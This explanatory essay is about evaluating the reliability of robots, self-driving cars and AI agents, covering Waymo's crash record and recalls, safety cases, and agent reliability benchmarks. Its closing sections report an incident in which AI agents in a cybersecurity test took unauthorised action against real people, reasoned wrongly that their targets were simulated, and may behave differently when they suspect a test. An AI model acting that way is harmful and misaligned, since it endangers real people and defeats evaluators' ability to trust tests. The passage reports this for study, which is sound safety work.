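*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes a Simplex arrangement with a learned monitor. A neural network estimates whether the fallback controller can still bring the robot from its current state to a stable posture. The researchers ran the monitor on a physical G1 humanoid. Ding and colleagues object that the monitor yields a probability rather than a certifiable guarantee.

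### A standard in draft, and what one maker publishes

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers legged or wheeled industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, with a second part on installing such robots to follow. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* describes a three-year project that began in July 2025, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. China is at an earlier stage. Xinhua reported on 2 December 2026 that the industry ministry was seeking comments on plans to write mandatory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety.

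Manufacturers are selling walking robots in the meantime. The American company Agility Robotics makes a humanoid called Digit that mostly moves plastic bins. According to NVIDIA, Agility refines Digit's whole-body controller by reinforcement learning in simulation. Agility's engineers also script thousands of stress tests with different floor friction, aisle widths and shoves to find what makes the robot lose its balance.

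Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's robot that had an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. The Robot Report reports that the computer's safety functions meet performance level d. Agility still decided this wasn't enough to protect people nearby, and kept every robot it deployed behind barriers.

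Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without walls separating it from people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI and new sensors to detect people, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. A seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall. The reason for the change is commercial, as an Agility executive said a warehouse can't put 150 robots behind 150 sets of walls.

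By then Agility's robots had worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites. Those hours are good evidence that Digit can do its job, but little evidence of how safely it behaves among people, because the robots worked behind barriers. In these accounts, Agility doesn't say how often Digit falls when it stops, how often it fails to detect someone, or what distance it keeps. According to Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work*, an officially recognised American test laboratory has also approved Digit on one customer's production line. But no laboratory can yet test it against a finished standard for robots that balance.

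### What buyers ask for in a trial

Customers usually test a robot before they commit to it. BMW Group describes four stages: an assessment on paper, laboratory tests with tasks from its own factories, a short deployment in a plant, and then a pilot. In 2025 it ran a ten-month pilot of Figure 02, a walking humanoid, in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding and moved more than 90,000 of them in about 1,250 operating hours. BMW concluded that humanoids can do precise, repetitive work safely, but it did not publish a success rate or the number of times a person had to step in.

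*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, published by the robot's maker, Figure, lists three targets: a cycle of 84 seconds, correct placement of all three parts in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. It doesn't report whether the robot met them. The totals imply 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of operation, though the robot may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line. At that rate, the robot would complete about 240 cycles in a ten-hour shift, so the placement target would allow two failures per shift. Neither company says how much of the robot's movement came from a learned policy.

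Siemens tested HMND 01, a wheeled humanoid robot, by having it carry containers at an electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot's maker, the British company Humanoid, trains its policies with reinforcement learning. Siemens (2026) reports that the robot met all its targets, including 60 containers an hour, more than eight hours of uptime and an autonomous success rate above 90%. The on-site trial lasted two weeks and also required the robot to work autonomously for more than 30 minutes at a stretch, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Siemens complete proof of concept to test humanoid robots* (2026).

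At 60 containers an hour, a robot that barely met the 90% target would fail six times an hour and have only a 4% chance of getting through 30 containers without a failure. So either its true success rate was much higher or the 30 minutes could include failed attempts. Siemens measured success with and without human help, but the companies reported both figures only as "above 90%", so readers can't tell how much help the robot needed. Siemens also sells the software that connects such robots to a factory, so it isn't a disinterested customer.

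These were trials, but Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed a commercial contract after a year-long pilot. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Toyota Canada signs humanoid robot deal with Agility* reports that the subsidiary ordered seven Digits for its plant in Woodstock, Ontario. BMW has also continued, announcing in June that Figure's next model would sort parts at Spartanburg (BMW Group, 2026).

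The published targets are nearly all for performance (speed, uptime and task success rate). The limit on interventions comes closest to predictability, but it only covers how often the robot needs help. A robot could meet it without anyone knowing when the next failure would come. Buyers may have asked for more in private, but a dropped container costs little, and a factory that has already limited the harm a robot can do to people has little reason to insist on predicting each drop.

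## Road records and safety cases

The humanoid robots in these factory trials mostly ran for weeks or months, often behind barriers, whereas Waymo's taxis have driven hundreds of millions of miles on public roads with no human driver. A record like this includes encounters with drunk drivers, odd roadworks and mistakes by the firm's own staff, many of which nobody thought to simulate. It also includes actual injuries, not just substitutes such as time to collision. But much of it comes from software that the firm has since replaced.

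### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes involving its cars, regardless of fault, and estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

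| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 95% (85–99%) |

The crash counts can be calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

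The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers, and 7 involving pedestrians, compared with 93. They had only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions than expected for human drivers, 88 compared with 169, and these make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals don't separate crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from those in which the Waymo hit someone else.

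Waymo's researchers did this analysis, using methods from their peer-reviewed papers. The crash reports are public, because federal rules require companies to report even minor crashes, but the mileage comes from Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles.

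*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, which doesn't require mileage. The result is consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. This is a useful check on the pattern of reductions, but it can't confirm that the total fell by 82% without mileage.

### Objections to the human benchmark

Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on surface streets and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74%.

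The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as the competent and careful driver in the UN rules. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on today's roads, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles unimpaired people drive.

Another objection is that a taxi travelling empty has nobody inside to injure. Waymo points out that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes with an airbag deployment, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

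Such errors would cancel the result for injuries only if together they made the human rate more than five times too high. That seems unlikely, so the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on these streets is well supported.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, crashes would kill about three people over 271 million miles of human driving, so even a record of no deaths would be only just convincing. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' restriction to pre-mapped urban roads.

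Predicting Waymo's safety in a new city also means extrapolating beyond the data. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67. Waymo's percentage reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mostly because human crash rates differ between cities. Waymo's own rate has varied less and would be a better guide to a sixth city than the percentage reduction, but not to a snowy city, since none of the five gets much snow.

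### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them by version would leave too few crashes to compare. Recent miles make up more of the total only because the fleet has grown. The record describes the versions as a group, and a new version could be better or worse.

Suppose Waymo installed a new version in every car on the same day and started counting miles from zero. The fleet drove roughly 3.75 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. By Kalra and Paddock's method, the new version would have to drive 0.8 million miles without an injury crash to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower injury rate than human drivers, which would take the fleet a day or two. Showing the same for serious injuries would take 14 million miles without one, or about four weeks. For deaths it would take 275 million miles, or almost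 a year and a half, and Waymo would probably have replaced the version long before then.

Showing that the new version is no worse than the old one is harder still. If its serious crash rate were three times Waymo's past rate, the fleet would average about 1.5 serious crashes in twelve weeks instead of 0.5, a difference too small to detect from the count.

Developers try to apply evidence from earlier versions to a new one in two ways. In regression testing, they rerun situations that earlier versions handled correctly. They also release the new version to a few cars first. If a fault appears once in a million miles, it has a 17% chance of occurring during a week's trial in 5% of Waymo's fleet, and an 85% chance during a week in half the fleet. Someone also has to recognise the fault, which may not cause a crash.

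An update can create a fault out of parts that worked before, as Waymo's August 2025 release did. Waymo's cars have a feature that moves them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm would sometimes classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

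According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the American road safety agency (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), the company deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and a corrected version reached the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. By then police or other authorities had issued 12 citations. There were no collisions, so a crash count would not have revealed the problem.

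### A claim, an argument and evidence

A safety case is an argument that the next version should be safe, and the last version's record is only part of the evidence. UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should contain. Developers must state their claims, support them with arguments and evidence, and consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes. The standard does not prescribe a particular set of road tests or a maximum crash rate. An independent assessor checks the finished case. Developers must also choose measurements to monitor in service, so that a bad reading shows which claim was wrong.

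A simplified chain for school buses, invented for illustration, might look like this:

- Claim: the car stays stopped for a school bus until the bus retracts its stop arm.
- Argument: the car recognises the bus and its signals, no other goal can override the duty to wait, and a remote worker answers correctly if the car asks for help.
- Evidence: recognition tests on new recordings, simulated encounters rerun for every release, audits of the remote workers' answers, and a count of buses passed illegally per thousand encounters.

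The August release invalidated the part of the argument about other goals, and the part about remote workers failed on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. The November fix couldn't have prevented this because it corrected the car's priorities, not the remote worker's answer.

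Writing the safety argument down makes it easier to see what a fix leaves uncovered, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of the right weakness. To find the weakness in the 2025 software, an assessor would have had to ask whether a feature for letting buses through could make a car pass a bus.

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company decides that a release is ready. Waymo applies twelve acceptance criteria to safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. Together they test whether the system meets its requirements, performs well in the intended place, keeps known risks under control and has monitoring that can catch new ones. Waymo's Safety Framework Steering Committee and Safety Board help ensure that the remaining risk stays within targets set beforehand. The announcement gives no figures for those targets, so an outsider can't learn from it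 how much risk Waymo accepts.

Both bodies are internal. After the school-bus fault, another internal group, the Field Safety Committee, ordered the software correction, and the Safety Board decided on the recall. Regulators can refuse or restrict deployment even if all of these groups approve it. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces stricter safety-readiness criteria for the department's permits.

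A firm that can no longer support a claim can narrow it. In a separate 2026 recall, NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a remedy. All affected cars had these changes by 20 April.

### Cruise and the missing footage

In 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was running driverless cars in San Francisco and had published comparisons in which they crashed less often than human drivers. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which is a normal way to reach a minimal-risk condition. This dragged her about 6 metres and injured her further.

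The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video Cruise showed its officials on 3 October ended before the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that employees had meant to rely on the video instead of explaining it, had trouble with their internet connection, and had not told the officials about the dragging.

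The DMV knew about the initial collision for three weeks without suspending the permits, then suspended them 11 days after it received the full footage. That timing suggests the collision alone was not enough to prompt the suspension. But the DMV learned of the dragging and the failure to disclose it at almost the same time, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed to the decision.

Cruise later recalled the software in 950 cars to correct the behaviour, but it paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine over crash reports that left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Its withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that a partner left because the cars were unpredictable.

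### California's freeway ban

Waymo's loss of access to California's freeways in November 2026 is a clearer test, because the DMV's stated reasons concerned how the cars drove. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June to stop them entering construction zones, after 13 such cases in April and May. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year.

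On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. On 30 November *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals.

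Waymo's good average crash rate did not prevent the freeway ban. But that average comes from surface streets, where the DMV let the company keep operating, so an official who cared only about crash rates would have had no comparable freeway result to rely on. The DMV's stated reason was instead its concern about "recurring incursions" despite earlier corrections, as quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). By November these incursions were no longer a surprise, but Waymo had wrongly predicted that its corrections would stop them.

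Federal regulators responded to Waymo's school-bus violations in much the same way. Austin's school district reported another violation on 1 December 2025, two weeks after every car had received the corrected software, according to CBT News. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began examining the remedy in November 2026, and that most of the reported incidents had happened after the remedy was completed. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) explains the company's further argument that recall procedures are poorly suited to continually updated software.

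Comparison with human drivers also did not settle whether Waymo's handling of school buses was acceptable. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before deciding to issue the recall. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* reports that when Waymo announced the recall, its safety chief cited a pedestrian injury rate twelve times lower than human drivers' but said that Waymo should still do better.

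These cases don't show that regulators object to unexpected behavior in itself. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA expresses concern about both "unexpected driving behaviors" and violations of school bus laws, and passing a stopped bus was both unexpected and illegal. NHTSA also asks Waymo for the exact software version in each incident, which would help investigators find out whether an update caused the problem. Unexpected behavior that was legal and harmless, such as a pointless detour, would probably not have led to a recall.

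Regulators do not always respond more harshly when someone is injured. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in January 2026 after a Waymo hit and injured a child. Waymo's driverless service continued, whereas the freeway ban followed incidents with no reported injuries. The contrast is only suggestive because the agencies have different powers, but regulators may tolerate some crashes from a car with a good record and be much less patient when a firm says it has fixed a dangerous behaviour and the behaviour returns.

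## Repeated and held-out tests of AI agents

Regulators judged Waymo's software largely by what its cars had done on the road. Developers can learn more about an AI agent before they release it, because they can reset a test database or a folder of files and give the agent the same task again. Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had no formal benchmark, so researchers have produced much of the evidence from repeated tests.

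Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton divide an agent's reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They measure these with twelve scores from 0 to 1.

### The same task five times

The main consistency score compares repeated attempts at each task. If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of its attempts, its score for that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2,$$

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds half the time scores $(2 \times 0.5 - 1)^2 = 0$. A success rate of 80% gives $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and 100% gives 1. An agent that always fails at a task also scores 1, since its owner knows what to expect.

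Two agents with the same accuracy can therefore score very differently. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four scores 1, and its owner can give those four tasks to someone else. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. The hypothetical self-driving cars in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* differ in a similar way.

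Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which is too few for a precise measurement. An agent with a 50% chance of success will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, so its expected score is 0.2 instead of 0. For an agent with an 80% chance of success, the expected score is about 0.49 instead of 0.36. The published scores are therefore somewhat too high for erratic agents.

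Other scores compare how the agent went about the task on different runs. Suppose it searches, reads and then edits a file on one run, but reads, searches and then edits on the next. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so the score for mix is 1. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two changes, so the score for order is $1 - 2/3 \approx 0.33$. Auditors might care about the order even when both runs succeed. Another score falls as the agent's cost and running time vary more between runs, which matters to anyone setting a budget.

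### Rewording, faults and broken rules

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when users phrase their requests differently scores 0.75. The researchers made three kinds of change:

- They had a language model rewrite each request in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
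- They changed the format of dates, field names and other data without changing the meaning.
- They made 20% of the agent's calls to its tools run into a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

Although the test injects faults into 20% of calls, only about 2% of calls fail permanently. In the published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. An agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one permanent failure.

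For safety, a language model reads the record of each run and looks for broken rules, such as changing a booking without the customer's confirmation. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, which count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of violations}.$$

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability figure because an average can hide rare but severe failures. The score itself has the same drawback to some extent. An agent with medium violations in 10% of its runs and one with severe violations in 5% both score 0.95.

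### Does the agent know when it has failed?

Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability, in their narrow sense of the word, by asking the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that its answer is correct. They then check the agent's calibration and discrimination. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. An agent discriminates well if it states higher confidence on the tasks where it succeeded than on those where it failed.

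Take two invented agents that each attempt ten tasks, succeed on six and fail on four.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence on the six successes | 60% | 90% |
| Stated confidence on the four failures | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration score | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Discrimination score | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Combined score | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Agent A states 60% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on six, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its owner still can't tell from the stated confidence which four results are wrong. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Because A's confidence is always the same, every pair ties and it scores 0.5, no better than guessing.

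Agent B is badly overconfident about the tasks it fails. Its calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, with tasks grouped by stated confidence and each group weighted by its share of the tasks. The gap is 10 points for the six successes and 80 points for the four failures, so the weighted average is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.80 = 0.38$ and the score is 0.62. Yet B is more useful to an owner who knows this pattern, because checking every task with stated confidence below 85% would catch every failure.

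The combined score is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Of these scores, only this one counts toward the overall reliability figure, and the two agents score almost the same on it.

The agent states its confidence only after it has finished, which is early enough to stop a wrong report from reaching a customer but too late to stop the agent from deleting a file. The test also uses only the agent's own estimates. Someone who had studied its past failures, or a separate model trained to predict them, might be more accurate. Rabanser and colleagues chose self-assessment because it is practical for ordinary users, who usually cannot access a commercial model's internal workings.

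### What two years of new models changed

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model attempted two sets of tasks:

- GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. People typically get more than 90% of them right.
- τ-bench puts the agent in the role of an airline's customer service representative, who changes bookings and issues refunds. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the researchers used the other 26.

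They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words wherever the provider allowed it. Some variation remained, because a busy server can round numbers slightly differently between runs. Such differences matter little for a frozen antenna controller, but in an agent they can change one word, which may change the next web search and the steps after it.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years. It rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's tasks are more open-ended. Consistency remained low for all models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but carried them out in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve the same task.

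Calibration improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. The newest models also broke fewer rules in customer service. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare.

Most agents coped well with technical failures and changed formats, but some handled rewording much better than others. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rewording. The automatic retries may explain part of the difference.

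These high robustness scores also make overall progress look slower, because the fault and format scores make up two-ninths of the reliability figure and, already close to 1, have little room to rise. The low consistency scores are stronger evidence of a real problem, especially since measuring consistency over five runs tends to overstate it.

The τ-bench results are also imprecise because they cover only 26 tasks. For an agent with 80% accuracy that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so only large differences between two models are meaningful. Mistakes in the answer key also distort measured predictability, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, predictability improved for almost every agent.

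### Would a better model make these measures unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a capable enough agent will be reliable. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can state 100% confidence every time without being wrong. They agree that this holds for an agent with perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep devising harder tasks. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways.

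The objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because consistency has to rise well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average success rate is $\bar p$, its consistency score is at least $(2\bar p - 1)^2$. That minimum is 0.16 at 70% accuracy, 0.64 at 90%, and 0.96 at 99%. Harder tests from researchers also don't make a company's refund process any harder. For a fixed and fairly simple job, better models may well make the consistency score redundant.

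High accuracy and consistency scores may not make other measures redundant. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day with 99.9% accuracy gets ten wrong each day. Its consistency score would be at least 0.996, but that wouldn't show which refunds were wrong or whether each error cost the company $5 or $50,000.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports discrimination scores for 16 agents, including several newer than those in the Princeton study. Accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated (−0.12). Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest discrimination score, 0.711, but was among the least accurate. Newer models weren't clearly better at discrimination, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.652 and GPT-5.6-Sol 0.640. All the agents were between 66% and 76% accurate on a single kind of task, so the results don't show how well an agent with 99% accuracy would discriminate.

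### How much must a person check?

Chatrath and colleagues developed Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment (READY) at the AI company Scale AI. An oversight policy sets which results a person must review, and READY looks for the cheapest policy that reaches a required level of reliability.

The test consists of 750 clinical audits. In one type of case, the agent has to establish from an intensive-care patient's record whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It must find the patient's normal creatinine level (a marker of kidney function), the time of the scan and the later measurements, check whether the patient was already on dialysis, and apply the clinical standard. The agent answers yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous, and states its confidence. The oversight policy accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise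 sends the case to a clinician.

Reliability here is the expected share of correct answers from the agent and the reviewers together:

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,h.$$

The agent's answers are accepted without review in a share $c$ of cases and are correct in a share $a$ of those. Reviewers are correct in a share $h$ of the rest. The main analysis uses an assumed value of 90% for $h$, because no clinician reviewed the cases for the study.

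Chatrath and colleagues first use 375 cases to choose the threshold that needs the least review while keeping reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target. They then apply that threshold, unchanged, to the other 375 cases, which were held out. The agent qualifies only if the 95% lower confidence bound on reliability reaches the target. DEPLOY-RL uses a similar procedure for industrial controllers.

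With a target of 76%, five of the agents did as follows:

| Agent | Accuracy without review | Cases reviewed | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 22.4% | 83.9% | 80.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
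| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with full review |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 needs about a third more review because its discrimination score is lower, at 0.601 compared with 0.681. The held-out test matters in cases like GLM-5.2's, where the estimate is above 76% but the evidence isn't strong enough to rule out a lower true figure. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five confidence levels across all its cases, which left few thresholds to choose from, and none short of full review met the target on the first 375 cases.

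Across a range of targets, 95% of the policies tested qualified with the 5-point margin, but only 46% would have qualified without it. A threshold that is barely good enough on the cases used to choose it is usually slightly too lenient.

### Why so much review adds so little

Reviewing 39% of GPT-5.4's cases raises accuracy from 72.8% to an estimated 82.8%, a gain of about ten percentage points. The 76% figure is the minimum for the lower bound, not the estimate itself.

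The gain from review is modest for so much work, because many of the reviewed answers were already correct. If GPT-5.4 was as accurate on the held-out cases as on the first 375, about 64% of the answers it sent for review were correct. Reviewers raise that to 90%, a gain of about 26 points on the 39% of cases they review, or ten points overall. For Sonnet 5, only about 46% of the reviewed answers were correct, so each review was more useful.

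The agent's stated confidence also accounts for only part of the reliability gained from review. If a company sent a random 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to reviewers, reliability would be about 79.5%. Choosing cases by confidence instead adds just over three points for GPT-5.4 and nearly eight for Sonnet 5.

These results assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if they were right only 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they were right at least 80.5% of the time. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that the cases an agent sends for review may be harder than average, so 90% may be too high. They also cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A reviewer may approve a report that is wrong but persuasive.

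The assumption also means that no policy can exceed 90% reliability. To reach a target of 85%, every agent would have to send more than 90% of its cases to reviewers. If clinicians are right 90% of the time, having them review everything is more reliable than any policy that accepts some of the agent's answers. With Sonnet 5, a hospital would avoid about 70% of the reviews but lose roughly four points of reliability. That might be worthwhile for a retrospective audit, but it would not meet Aumayr and colleagues' standard of doing at least as well as the existing system.

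Scale AI also has a commercial interest in this kind of testing because it sells evaluation services and human-labelled data to companies building and using AI. Several of the researchers also created the clinical benchmark. The researchers designed READY as an open testbed, which makes it easier for others to repeat the analysis with a different target or their own measurements of reviewers.

### From test cases to real work

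Both studies use tasks that are tidier than most jobs. GAIA questions have short factual answers, and a language model plays the customers in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues tested each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and a different set could change the results. READY uses a more realistic workflow, but in its experiment a person steps in only after the agent has finished. If a reviewer corrects an agent halfway through, everything it does afterwards may change, and researchers can't measure that effect from saved runs.

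In conventional engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't apply this definition to general agents, because an agent can encounter any web page, tool or instruction, and nobody can list the conditions or say how common each one is. READY comes closer to the conventional definition because it covers only one type of work and a defined population of cases, much as a car can be limited to a narrow operating domain. A good result for kidney audits is therefore little evidence of how the same agent would handle insurance claims.

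Updates weaken the evidence further, because READY ties each result to a particular version of the agent, its tools and the scoring method. A company that changes only its reliability target can recalculate from the saved runs, but a material change to the agent means running the cases again. A company that adjusts its policy after seeing the held-out results also needs new held-out cases, each with a trustworthy answer to compare against. For specialised work, obtaining those answers could be the most expensive part.

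Repeated tests can also miss rare but serious behaviour. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122 across several models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine out of 43 for its own model, Claude Mythos 5. Even at that rate, a tester who ran the model only five times would have had a 31% chance of seeing no unauthorised action. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

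### When an agent suspects a test

All of these tests rely on an agent behaving the same way in a test as in real work. It may not do so if it can tell the two apart, or if it mistakes real work for a test.

AISI (2026) examined this possibility in its October report on the incident, which caused no real-world harm. The full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the original test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

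An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual because it expects someone to grade it, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the worse behaviour as important evidence rather than dismissing it as an artefact of the test, even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because the people in the July incident were real, and a deployed agent could also wrongly conclude that nobody can get hurt.

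Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better in this kind of test because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Improvements from training could carry over to real work, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test would not.

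Held-out cases protect against a policy that fits the first set of cases too closely, but an agent may recognise both sets as tests and behave differently for a customer. Its results on the two sets could then agree closely and still be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. READY's lower confidence bound allows for chance variation between cases, but not for this difference in behaviour.

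## Whether guards and fallbacks work for AI agents
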